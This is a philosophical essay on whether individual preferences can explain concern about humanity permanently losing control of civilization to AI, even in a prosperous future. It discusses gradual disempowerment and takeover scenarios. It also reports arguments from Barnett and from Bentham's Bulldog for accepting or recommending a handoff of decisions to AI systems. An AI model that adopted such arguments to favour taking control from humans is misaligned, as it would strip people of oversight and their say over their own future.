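# Can individual preferences account for concern about humanity's collective fate?

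## The proposal and the case it has to explain

Many people think that human extinction would be worse than the sum of the deaths it involved. Many also think that something would be lost if human beings lived on but stopped directing their own civilization. Philosophers disagree about what kind of loss this could be. Individualism about value is the view that an outcome is better or worse only through what is good or bad for individuals. Holism about value is the view that a whole, such as humanity or a civilization, can have a value that does not consist in what is good for its members. A holist can therefore say that something valuable is lost when humanity is lost, while an individualist has to find somebody for whom the outcome is bad. One way is to count what people want to happen in the world, including things they will never see or that will happen after they die. If people want humanity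 to last and to run its own affairs, perhaps it is bad for them when it doesn't.

The proposal is easiest to test on a future in which everybody fares well, because the ordinary explanations for concern (pain, poverty, early death) do not apply there.

### The comfortable future

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how such a future might arrive without any AI system plotting for power. They think economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend; labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which has given governments a reason to build schools and extend the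 vote. If AI systems come to do most of the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends, and people's ability to steer these systems weakens too.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment. The economy grows fast and labour's share of it falls toward zero, but people stay well off through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income. AI systems make more and more of the decisions, until almost all economic activity may serve ends unrelated to human beings. Human culture might thrive and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have new tools and wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the harsher result, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy in a world that looks rich by economic measures.

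The paper gives two rather different answers about how bad the mild version would be. On the economy, it says that even if nobody's quality of life fell, humanity would suffer an enormous loss of potential, because it could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. On culture, it says that the outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but that people who can't steer their culture are more exposed to harmful ideologies and addictive content. If we suppose that people really do go on faring well, that practical concern drops out, and only the claim about lost potential still needs explaining.

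In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes three things that "disempowerment" can mean. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Not all power over others is illegitimate, and Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who orders the players about with their consent and for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization, whether that influence is exercised democratically or at the whim of a single human dictator.

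An individualist can easily account for concern about domination and incapacitation, because both happen to particular people and are bad for them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes people who stop deciding for themselves what to believe, whom to love and how to live, and holds that no reward could make up for that. An individualist can agree, since the person who loses autonomy is the one who is worse off. Only disenfranchisement is hard for an individualist to explain, because humanity can lose its say over civilization while each person keeps a say over their own life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, and treats it as always relative to who has it and at what level. On this definition, individuals can have control even when humanity has none.

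In the comfortable-future case, AI systems direct civilization. Everyone alive is healthy, secure and prosperous, chooses their own way of life, and enjoys it. Humans no longer influence civilization's course and have no realistic way to regain that influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or permanently cripple human civilization, lists as a separate endpoint a future in which humans are numerous and prosperous but powerless. The loss of power must be permanent, so temporary delegation is excluded. The paper also notes that formal authority could outlast real authority, so the comfortable future may well include parliaments that no longer have real power.

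Two stipulations in the case are open to challenge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the comfort would last; they think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, since human flourishing takes a lot of resources. And on a common account of domination, people are dominated by anyone who could control them at will, even if that control is never used. Bales grants that very capable AI systems would probably dominate people in this sense, but adds that the systems might build institutions that limit their own power. Suppose they have, and suppose the comfort lasts. These assumptions are meant to ensure that whatever still seems wrong with the case isn't a disguised fear of being starved or controlled, not to predict what will happen.

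With those fears set aside, it is hard to describe disenfranchisement as a sum of individual losses, because hardly anyone alive today has any noticeable influence on where civilization is heading. A typical citizen of a democracy has one vote among millions, and a great many people don't have even that. If disenfranchisement is still a loss, what is lost seems to belong to everybody together.

### Is anything lost?

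Holists take that appearance at face value. Most of their arguments are about extinction, but there is a simple rival explanation of why extinction would be bad, which is that it would prevent a vast number of good lives. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) calls this explanation Opportunity Cost. It is controversial because some philosophers have the intuition that adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse, which John Broome named the intuition of neutrality. The rival explanation doesn't apply to the comfortable future, because the population there can be as large and as happy as anyone likes.

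Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, rejects the happy-lives explanation and argues that the reason to sustain humanity is its final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that environmental holists make a similar claim about ecosystems and species, which they think matter in their own right despite having no interests. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, observes that few people, when pressed, use "humanity" to mean just the set of humans now living. Most seem to have in mind something like a corporate entity, independent of its parts.

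Knutzen's own view is that certain further cultural developments, in science, art and morals, would be good, and that extinction would be bad because it would prevent them. Knutzen sees generations as fellow participants in a drama that has barely started.

Neither view obviously implies a loss in the comfortable future. Humanity still exists there, so someone who wants to conserve it has apparently succeeded. Culture may be advancing faster than ever, so someone who wants the great projects finished may get that too. To find a loss, Frick's holist would have to add that directing itself is part of what makes humanity worth conserving, and Knutzen's would have to add that humans must be the ones to finish the projects. Both additions are natural enough, but each needs its own argument.

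Other philosophers object to an earlier step in the argument. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) replies to Knutzen that if a history can be meaningful in the way a life can, this gives us quite different reasons to prevent extinction from the ones Knutzen draws. In *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against all views on which humanity has value beyond the welfare of the people in it.

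Some writers see little or nothing to mourn in something close to the comfortable future. Matthew Barnett (2025), in a forum comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, compares humanity with the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. The aristocracy lost its relative power, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily end up worse off, since the economy was growing, and most other people ended up better off. Humans could likewise live on their property and trade with AI systems, much as retirees live on savings, while the AI systems pursue their own goals, as grown children do. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans could sell in such a world and whether dolphins could ever have written laws that kept humans out of their habitat. Those are good questions about whether the comfort would last, but they don't affect Barnett's evaluative point that a class can decline without any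 member of it being harmed.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, goes further and recommends disenfranchising humans, or something very near it. It argues that humans should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, well tested, much more intelligent than people, and willing to revise their values in response to moral argument. The essay gives three replies to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans. First, most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping humans in control is likely to disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. Second, humans could keep the solar system and leave the rest of the cosmos to AI. Third, a say in decisions may be valuable only because it tends to produce good ones, which would explain why nobody thinks the public must vote on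 cancer treatments.

These replies differ over whether humans lose anything. The appeal to digital minds accepts that they do but claims the loss is outweighed. Only the remark about the value of having a say denies that there is a loss. The offer of the solar system falls between the two, and it conflicts with Bales's definitions. Bales describes almost the same arrangement, with humans flourishing on Earth and AI systems building a civilization across the Milky Way, as a case in which humanity is largely disenfranchised. Bales does not settle whether that would be bad. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a fair bargain because human preferences, in general, give little weight to what happens to most of the universe's resources. That is a factual claim about what people want, and the proposal depends partly on such claims.

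### Who could it be bad for?

Barnett's example of the aristocracy shows why individualism attracts people. The decline of the aristocracy stops sounding like a misfortune once we ask which aristocrat was worse off. Asking the same question about nations, races and churches has often helped defend people against those who would sacrifice them to such groups. But an individualist who feels that the comfortable future is missing something has to look for the loss in the lives of people who are, by stipulation, faring well. Whether those lives can contain such a loss depends on what faring well consists of.

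Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that Derek Parfit made standard in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonism is the theory that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. According to the preference-satisfaction theory, or desire satisfactionism, a person's life goes better when what they want happens and worse when it does not. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

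Hedonists find no loss in the comfortable future, because the people in it are content. If those people were distressed about having lost control, hedonists could count the distress, but on their view a good film or a mild sedative that relieved it would be as complete a remedy as the return of self-government.

Objective-list theorists can do better. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects preference-based utilitarianism as an ethics for AI and gives individual and collective participation a central place in human well-being. If taking part in running one's society is good for a person, people in the comfortable future lack a good, however cheerful they are. But they lack little of it, because they can still take part in families, clubs, towns and research groups. They have lost only participation in steering civilization as a whole, and, as noted, almost everyone had almost none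 of that to begin with. One could add a grander item to the list, such as belonging to a species that governs itself, and each person would then lose that good in full. But it is hard to see a reason to include this item other than the conviction that a self-governing humanity is a fine thing. That is the holist's conviction, restated as a good for each individual.

The preference-satisfaction theory avoids both difficulties. Nobody has to decide whether self-government belongs on a list. If a person wants humanity to direct itself and it does not, that person's preference is frustrated, and the size of the frustration depends on how much they cared, not on how much power they had. A preference is satisfied, like a condition in a contract, when the world turns out as its holder wanted, regardless of what the holder feels or whether they ever hear about it.

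Many people reject that last clause. They accept an experience requirement, which is the claim that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects that person's experience. Every hedonist accepts it, but so can non-hedonists, for instance those who hold that knowledge and friendship are good for people only as far as people experience them. The requirement fits the common-sense view that what you don't know can't hurt you. If it is true, preferences about a future one will never see are irrelevant to how one's life goes, and the proposal fails.

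Two famous examples count against it. In the essay *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel imagines a man whose friends betray him, despise him and mock him behind his back, but treat him politely to his face. He never finds out, and his days pass just as they would have if the friendships had been real. Most readers judge that something bad has happened to him. Nagel adds that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, and that it would be peculiar to think their unhappiness is what makes it bad.

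In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine, a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain to produce any experiences the person has chosen in advance, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person in the tank believes these things are really happening. Nozick expected readers to refuse a lifetime in the tank and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them.

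The experience machine is weaker evidence than Nagel's example, because people may refuse to plug in mostly out of attachment to the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave for a real life they knew nothing about, and close to half preferred to stay. Nagel's example doesn't have this problem, because nobody in it chooses anything and the man's experiences are the same in both versions.

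Still, neither example is enough to support the proposal. The betrayed man's friends are part of his life, as are the novel the person in the tank never wrote and the friend they never made. Who steers civilization three centuries from now is not part of anyone's life today in that way. Someone could drop the experience requirement because of Nagel and still think an unseen event can be bad for a person only if it is about that person.

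### The argument and its two versions

With the experience requirement out of the way, the individualist can argue as follows.

1. People want humanity to flourish and to direct itself.
2. When something a person wants does not come about, that is bad for the person, even if he or she never feels it.
3. In the comfortable future, humanity does not direct itself.
4. So the comfortable future is, in that respect, bad for the people who wanted otherwise.

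The argument doesn't assume that humanity, or any other whole, has a value of its own. Premise 1 is about what people want, so surveys can provide evidence on it, while premise 2 is a philosophical claim. The conclusion is only that the comfortable future is bad for people in one respect, which leaves open how bad it is and whether other things make up for it. The argument also doesn't favour humans as such. Barnett uses preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy preferences as far as possible no matter whose they are, to argue against giving human interests priority, since AI systems may have preferences too. Counting preferences therefore means counting the human loss, but it doesn't settle whether other considerations outweigh that loss.

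Premise 2 can mean two things, and people who defend the proposal do not always say which they have in mind. On the welfare version, frustrating a preference lowers the well-being of the person who holds it. If a woman wanted humanity to govern itself and it does not, her life is somewhat worse than it would otherwise have been. This is the preference-satisfaction theory applied without restriction, and it fits individualism exactly, because the outcome's badness consists in its being bad for her. The difficulty is that anyone who holds this view must accept that events in a distant century, or a distant part of the galaxy, can make the life of someone now living in Leeds go worse.

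On the respect version, the preference has a claim on others whether or not its frustration affects her welfare. Similarly, if someone votes to raise her own taxes, officials must count her vote even though she may well be worse off if her side wins. They count it because she is one of the people entitled to a say, not as evidence about her welfare. A doctor who gives a patient a transfusion the patient has refused does wrong in a similar way, even if the patient lives longer for it. On this reading, the argument no longer depends on the strange claim about Leeds.

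But if, as the respect version allows, ignoring a preference need not be bad for its holder, then step 4 does not follow, and we can conclude at most that somebody has wronged her. That is a claim about how people ought to treat one another, whereas the individualist set out to explain why one outcome is worse than another. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would frustrate everyone's preference for its survival without disrespecting anybody. The route that Kulveit and colleagues describe is partly like the asteroid, because firms and governments each give way to competitive pressure and nobody decides that humans shall lose their say. When somebody does decide this, as in the handoff that Bentham's Bulldog recommends, the respect version can identify who has shown disrespect, but when nobody does, only the welfare version still applies.

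Both versions leave several questions open. Parfit doubted that your life goes better if a stranger you once met and wished well recovers, when you never hear of them again, and the people of the distant future are all strangers to us. Most people who now hold preferences about that future will be dead when it arrives, so the welfare version requires that the dead can be harmed. Polls on AI can show whether people want humanity to stay in charge, but what they would give up for it is a further question. Some of our preferences about how others live seem to concern things that are none of our business, and a wish about how future generations should run their world may be one of them. Adding up very many faint preferences also tends to justify terrible things when only a few people suffer them.

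Preferences can also disappear. A generation might freely agree to be the last, or a population might grow up under AI government and come to like it. If the loss consisted in frustrated preferences, it should shrink as those preferences fade, but a holist will say that it doesn't shrink at all.

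## A stranger's recovery and the limits of self-interest

A case from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, poses a problem for the welfare version of the argument. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and when the stranger later recovers, Parfit never hears about it. On the unrestricted preference-satisfaction theory, which counts all of a person's desires, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit thinks this is implausible and that we should reject the theory.

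Parfit's desire for the stranger's recovery is strong, kind and sensible, so the usual grounds for discounting a desire don't apply. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (2025), Barrett points out that even if Parfit kept wanting the recovery for years and then learned of it, the mere fact that his wish had come true still wouldn't seem to benefit him, so his ignorance isn't the whole problem.

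A wish about humanity's future resembles Parfit's wish about the stranger. Von Kriegstein (2018), in *Scales for Scope*, compares wanting to be a recognized authority in one's field with wanting people in the year 3000 to live decent lives, and finds it plausible that getting what one wants makes one's life go better in the first case but not in the second. James Griffin, who defended a desire-based theory in the 1980s, observed that any moderately decent person wants the people of the twenty-second century to be happy, and took this as a sign that such theories need a limit on which desires count. If that limit excludes wishes about humanity's future, hardly anyone is worse off when humanity stops directing itself.

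Philosophers call the search for this limit the scope problem, and people working on other questions often assume that somebody will solve it. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, say that a preference theory must count only self-regarding preferences, but they call where to draw the line "a somewhat subtle matter" and don't pursue it. An individualist who wants to explain concern for humanity can't leave the question open, because the explanation depends on whether that concern is self-regarding.

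### Four people with the same wish

Imagine that humanity loses its say over civilization during the lifetimes of four people. Parliaments still sit and elections still take place, so none of the four can tell whether it has happened. All four want humanity to direct its own future, and they want it equally strongly.

The spectator has read several books about AI and holds firm opinions, but has never acted on them. The parent wants his daughter to grow up among people who settle their own affairs, and has taught her to expect to take part, but has done nothing about AI. The scientist leads the first stage of a survey of deep-sea life that should take three hundred years, with each generation of researchers deciding what the next stage will look for. AI systems now make these decisions, though researchers still sign off on them. The campaigner left a career in law and spent twenty years pressing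 for legislation to keep people in control of AI. Parliament passed the legislation, but it doesn't work.

On the unrestricted theory, the frustration of this wish makes all four worse off by the same amount.

### Desires about one's own life

Parfit's alternative is the Success Theory, on which a desire counts only if it is about the person's own life. If a woman wants people not to deceive her and they do, that is bad for her even if she never finds out. Parfit illustrates this limit with two cases of an exile who can never hear from his children. In one, he simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them. On the Success Theory, this isn't bad for him. In the other, he had worked to give the children a good education and good habits, and their lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made. That is bad for him, because he strongly wanted to be a successful parent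 but wasn't one.

By this rule, neither the spectator nor the parent has lost anything. The parent's daughter is thriving, and the way the parent raised her had nothing to do with humanity's decline. The scientist and the campaigner are worse off because each has failed at something they wanted to do with their lives.

Parfit admits that it may be unclear what the theory excludes, because people can rephrase any desire so that it mentions themselves. The exile could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that this isn't really a desire about his own life, and compares it to a Cambridge change, in which something new becomes true of a thing that hasn't really changed. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Lukas (2010),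 in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, objects that nobody has explained "about one's own life" well enough to exclude a desire to live in a world where the stranger recovers. That is fair, but a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side, and this desire looks like a clear case of one that isn't about one's own life.

Mark Overvold tried to make the boundary exact in a chapter of *The Limits of Utilitarianism*, edited by Miller and Williams (1982). Overvold started from self-sacrifice. A person who knowingly dies to save someone else is doing what he most wants to do, all things considered. If getting what one most wants is always in one's interest, then his death was in his interest and he sacrificed nothing, which is absurd. Overvold's solution is that a desire bears on someone's self-interest only if it meets two conditions:

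1. The thing desired could not be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time.
2. The person wants it because of his or her own part in it.

The first condition excludes the success of a social cause, which doesn't logically depend on any one supporter's existence. The second is meant to stop people from getting round the first by wanting to be "living in a world such that" the cause succeeds. To apply it, we imagine that the person has lost every desire for things that could happen without them, and ask what they would still want. Overvold's example is a man who wants to make his wife happy. This desire counts towards his self-interest if he mainly wants to be the one who makes her happy, but not if he has it only because he wants her to be happy.

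This rule excludes the spectator and the parent, as Parfit's does, but it has an odd result for the campaigner. Her failure counts against her self-interest if she was vain and mostly wanted to be the person who saved human self-government, but not if she was devoted and wanted people to stay in control no matter who secured it. The rule may be a reasonable account of selfishness, but it is a poor guide to how well her life went.

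Von Kriegstein raises another objection with the example of an author who wants readers to appreciate her books. Because they could do so after her death, the first condition excludes her desire even if they appreciate the books while she is alive. It excludes the scientist's hopes for the survey for the same reason. Von Kriegstein also objects that the rule admits a desire to live in a universe with an even number of stars, but this objection applies mainly to the first condition taken alone.

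### Aims, effort and achievement

Griffin himself suggested looking at how a desire enters a person's life. He might want both a stranger on a train to succeed and his own children to prosper, but only his children's prospering is one of his "central ends", on which the success of his life depends. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives the example of someone who wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition. Whether the star has it normally makes no difference to that person's well-being, but it might if the person were an astronomer who had devoted a lifetime to a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute.

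Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, says that a desire becomes a goal only when one intends to bring something about through one's own efforts, and that one achieves the goal only if those efforts help to produce it. If I start a company to get rich, go bankrupt, and then inherit millions from an uncle, I have become rich without achieving my goal. Portmore also thinks that more is at stake for people who have invested more. Suppose Abe believes that his only chance of reaching a goal is to press a button on his TV remote once. Bert, who wants the same thing just as badly, believes that he must press it for an hour a day for a year. Bert seems to stand to gain more from success. The philosopher Simon Keller would measure Bert's investment by the effort that helped him succeed, while Portmore measures it by what Bert gave up.

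These accounts fit the four people better than Overvold's does. The campaigner gave up a career, so on Portmore's view a lot depended on her success. The scientist also has an aim, while the spectator has only a wish. The parent is a mixed case, because his central end is that his daughter should prosper, and she does. He is worse off only if his idea of prospering included a share in running things. Even then, on Portmore's definition, that share isn't a goal of his unless he meant to do something to secure it.

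There is a good case for treating the campaigner this way. Lukas retells Joel Feinberg's story about Judy, who spends thirty years building up an institution. It collapses a month before she dies, and her friends hide this from her. It is easy to believe her life would have been better if the institution had survived.

Lukas nevertheless doubts that having an aim makes the difference. In a variation on Parfit's case, Parfit makes the stranger's cure a central aim, offers him some encouraging words, and chokes to death while enrolling in medical school. Years later the stranger remembers the words, comes out of a depression, takes his medicine and recovers. Lukas asks why the recovery should benefit Parfit here if it did not in the original case. But Parfit contributed only a few kind words to the recovery, and they helped in a way nobody could have foreseen. On Keller's principle, success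 of that kind counts for little, so Judy's thirty years are a fairer test.

A more serious difficulty for the individualist arises when someone gets what she wanted by luck. Suppose humanity had kept control only because AI research stalled, and the campaigner's laws had made no difference. On an achievement account, she would then be no better off in this respect than she is in the comfortable future, because she would not have achieved what she wanted. Her interest is in succeeding, and human self-government matters to that interest only because it was her goal.

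Von Kriegstein avoids this consequence by using a scale of commitment, which measures how far someone has acted, or resolved to act, to bring an outcome about, so that an idle wish scores zero. In one version of the stranger's case, he never thinks of the stranger again. In another, he secretly gives some money towards the medical bills. In a third, he starts a research foundation and devotes most of his time to finding a cure, though he never learns whether the stranger recovered. Von Kriegstein judges that the recovery is irrelevant to his well-being in the first version, somewhat relevant in the second, and more so in the third. Commitment counts even when something else brings the outcome about, so the campaigner would benefit if humanity kept control by luck. For things people believe have already happened, von Kriegstein instead measures the pleasure they take in them.

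### For whose sake

The closest example to the spectator's wish is the philosopher Wayne Sumner's wish for apartheid in South Africa to end. When it ended, he thought this had not made him better off, because he had wanted it for reasons of justice, not self-interest.

Barrett turns this thought into the rule that something is good for a person to the extent that the person wants it for his or her own sake. Desires differ in what people want, how strongly they want it, and for whose sake. A father, for example, can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. Parents usually want their children to do well for both reasons, which is why a child's misfortune can be bad for the parent too. Someone could in principle want the ill stranger to recover for his own sake rather than the stranger's. Barrett answers that once we add details to make this believable, such as an immediate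 sense of kinship, it is no longer strange to say that the recovery benefits the person who wants it.

This is a problem for the proposal, because I expect most people who worry about human control would say they want it for the sake of humanity or future generations, and few would say they want it for themselves. Even the campaigner may have no frustrated interest if she acted entirely for others. Dale Dorsey similarly points out that travelling to poor villages to vaccinate children may be the goal on which one person's success in life depends, but a sacrifice for someone else.

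But the rule may be too strict. Von Kriegstein thinks views like Sumner's confuse wanting something for oneself with benefiting from it. Parents who want their children to prosper purely for the children's sake surely don't benefit less than parents who want to live through them. If that is right, a campaigner who is devoted to the cause can lose as much as one who is motivated by vanity.

### Counting every desire

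Lukas prefers to accept the conclusion that Parfit finds implausible, and measures how good a life is by adding up its satisfied desires and subtracting its frustrated ones, each weighted by intensity. On this view, the combination of Parfit's wanting the stranger to recover and the stranger's recovering is good for Parfit, though the recovery alone is not. Lukas accepts that someone who wanted the number of atoms in the universe to be prime would likewise be better off if it were.

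Shelly Kagan objects that a benefit to a person must change the person. Two worlds might differ by only one distant atom, so that the total number of atoms is prime in one and not in the other. Someone who cares whether the number is prime has the same body and mind in both worlds, so it is hard to see how he could be better off in one of them. Lukas answers that well-being belongs to a life rather than to a body or mind, and that a life includes relations to things outside the person. A full biography would mention what someone wanted and whether it came about. I find this convincing for the campaigner, but much less so for the spectator.

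Lukas also points out that people have an enormous number of desires over a lifetime, perhaps millions. One mild wish would add so little to the total that we could easily mistake it for nothing. But Parfit's wish was strong, so this explains only part of our reaction.

The unrestricted theory may survive Overvold's objection. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood argues that even the simplest version allows for self-sacrifice if it takes the right form. This seems possible if the theory adds up satisfactions over a whole life, because a rescuer can satisfy her strongest desire today and lose decades of other satisfactions. Another approach restricts which desires count, but not by what they are about. *Which Desires are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2017) distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters to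 welfare. That restriction wouldn't exclude the spectator, who may be as attracted to human self-government as anyone.

The table shows whose interests the loss of human control frustrates under each rule.

| Rule | Spectator | Parent | Scientist | Campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas: every desire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parfit: desires about one's own life | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overvold: one's own existence and part in it | No | No | Only if she cares about her own part | Only if she cares about her own part |
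| Griffin: central ends | No | Only if it is part of his hopes for his daughter | Yes | Yes |
| Von Kriegstein: commitment | No | Slightly, at most | Yes | Yes |
| Barrett: for one's own sake | Probably not | Partly, perhaps | Depends on motive | Depends on motive |

The most believable rules keep the scientist and the campaigner and drop the spectator. That saves part of the proposal, because the individualist can name people for whom the comfortable future is bad. But on this subject nearly everyone is a spectator, so the rules also remove most of the people the proposal was counting on. (How much that matters depends on whether many small losses add up to a large one.)

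The loss that remains also depends on what people have worked for, when it shouldn't. Someone who had spent twenty years working for the handoff that Bentham's Bulldog recommends would gain from the comfortable future much as the campaigner loses. And if nobody had ever worked to keep people in control, or on anything that depended on it, there would be no loss of this kind, although humanity would be just as powerless. The unrestricted theory avoids that problem by counting spectators' preferences too. But it then treats their loss of human self-government the same way as the frustration of an equally strong wish about the number of atoms.

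### Being a member of humanity

The spectator might object that humanity's future, unlike the stranger's disease, is partly hers because she is human. She wants *us* to direct our future. A group's fate can be part of a member's own life, as when a player's team loses. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, holds that it is good for people to realize goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify, and some people may identify with humanity that strongly.

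If belonging to humanity is enough to make a desire about humanity self-regarding, then the ill stranger's recovery can benefit Parfit after all, because the stranger is human too and Parfit can want to belong to a humanity in which this man recovers. The desire about atoms would also count as self-regarding, because everyone belongs to the universe. But Parfit's shaving accident didn't happen to Confucius, even though both belonged to humanity, so belonging to a group doesn't mean that whatever happens to one member happens to the others.

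We could say instead that membership counts only for things the group does together. A team wins together, and perhaps humanity directs itself together, but nobody recovers from a disease on humanity's behalf. This excludes the stranger's recovery. But it also makes membership depend on taking part, and the spectator, like a fan rather than a player, has taken almost no part in steering civilization.

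Overvold's second condition suggests a better test. Suppose the spectator learns that another intelligent species, on a distant planet, is about to lose control of its civilization. If she minds this as much as she would mind humanity's loss of control, her wish has nothing to do with being human and isn't self-regarding. If she doesn't care, it matters to her that humanity is her own species, and its loss may be partly hers. Belonging to humanity can therefore give people a personal interest in its fate if they care about it because it is theirs, but not if they value self-government wherever it occurs. The first attitude resembles patriotism and may well be common. But many patriots want their country to be free for the country's sake, and someone who feels that way about humanity could pass Overvold's test and still fail Barrett's.

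## The cremation wish and the roller-coaster ride

The campaigner was still alive when humanity lost its say. The welfare version of the argument can cover people who die before then only if an event can be bad for someone already dead.

Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, discusses two cases that seem to call for opposite answers. In the first, Zed wants to be cremated but is buried. In the second, which the philosopher Richard Brandt devised in 1979, Brandt's six-year-old son decides to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride, but no longer cares about roller coasters when he turns fifty. Burying Zed seems bad for him, or at least unfair to him, while hardly anyone thinks the son loses something by skipping the ride. Yet in both cases the wish no longer exists by the time anyone could fulfil it.

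The scope problem hardly arises for Zed, because what happens to his body is about him if anything is. Overvold's rule excludes Zed's wish, but Overvold designed it to do so because he found it hard to see how anything that happens after people stop existing could serve their interests. The rule can't settle whether posthumous harm is possible, since Overvold had already decided that question when he wrote it.

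### From unfelt harm to posthumous harm

The usual argument that such events can be bad for the dead has two premises.

1. An event can be bad for someone without affecting that person's experience.
2. If so, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for that person.

Nagel's betrayed man supports the first premise. David Boonin's *Dead Wrong* (2019), a book-length defence of posthumous harm, relies on a similar case, in which Carol cheats on Bob and he never suspects. Timmerman (2022), reviewing the book in *David Boonin*, reports that Boonin also criticizes recent surveys about the experience machine. Their questions said that leaving would wipe people's memories, which is a good reason to stay whatever one thinks of reality.

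Timmerman doubts that any of this will move a reader who doesn't already think that Carol has made Bob's life worse. Hauskeller (2017), for example, holds in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* that a wife who cheats undetected wrongs her husband without harming him. Hauskeller compares wronging people to remembering them, which we can do when they are far away or dead, and compares harming them to kicking them, which we can do only if they are there.

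The best evidence for the second premise is a case of Jeff McMahan's, which Frugé (2022) retells in *Value after death*. A man is on holiday on a remote island. On Friday his life's work collapses at home, but the news can't reach the island until Monday, and on Sunday a shark kills him. If the collapse was a misfortune for him, it is hard to believe that it would have been no misfortune at all had it happened a day or two after his death.

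### The missing subject

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. The same argument applies to a burial. It relies on the existence requirement, the claim that an event can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists at that time. The words "in itself" are needed because the cause of a harm can come before its victim. A company that dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later may well harm Jules. But Jules will exist when the waste takes effect, whereas Zed will no longer exist at the time of the burial or afterward.

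Some philosophers look for something that outlasts Zed and can bear the harm in his place. In the 1970s Joel Feinberg suggested that a person's interests could do this, but he gave up the idea in 1984 because it made each interest sound like a little person. Daniel Sperling proposed a non-material "Human Subject" that always exists, and Frugé has suggested that people might continue after death as abstract entities. Heathwood asks how Zed could turn into such a thing, and how something that isn't conscious could fare well or badly. Raymond Belliotti's candidate is more believable: Zed's life in the biographer's sense, which can continue after he dies. But Belliotti thought that making Zed's life story worse is not the same as harming Zed. Individualists have a special reason to avoid all these substitutes, since anyone willing to say that an outcome is bad for an abstract entity might as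 well say that it is bad for humanity.

One could also reject the existence requirement and say that the burial is bad for Zed when it happens. Frugé thinks a person need only have been alive at some earlier time. In one of Frugé's cases, an agricultural entrepreneur called Aggie is on the island while the business at home collapses, contract by contract, from Friday to Monday. The shark kills Aggie on Sunday. Frugé finds it arbitrary to say that the harm stops on Sunday when the collapse continues. The case does suggest that Monday's losses count as much as Friday's, but it is weaker evidence about when they are bad for Aggie. Dating a harm to the event also gives odd results for wishes about the past. Heathwood imagines Fabienne, a recent convert to baseball who wishes that the Los Angeles Dodgers had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. If the harm occurs at the time of the event,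 Fabienne was slightly worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

Perhaps, then, the burial is bad for Zed, but at no particular time. This can't be true of harms in general, because a headache is bad for people while they have it. Someone could claim that it is true only of harms after death, but the only reason for that exception seems to be that it removes the difficulty.

Most defenders of posthumous harm prefer to say that the burial was bad for Zed while he was alive and wanted cremation. He existed then, so this view meets the existence requirement.

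### Making something true

George Pitcher, who defended the view in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984), answered the objection that it has the undertaker changing the past. He replied that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. If the world blew up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, that would make it true that Reagan, while in office, was the penultimate president. In Heathwood's more everyday example, Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another, which makes it true that the earlier cigarette was not her last, although nothing has happened to that cigarette. In the same way, the burial makes it true that Zed's wish was a frustrated one. If having a frustrated wish is bad for people while they have it, then it was bad for Zed.

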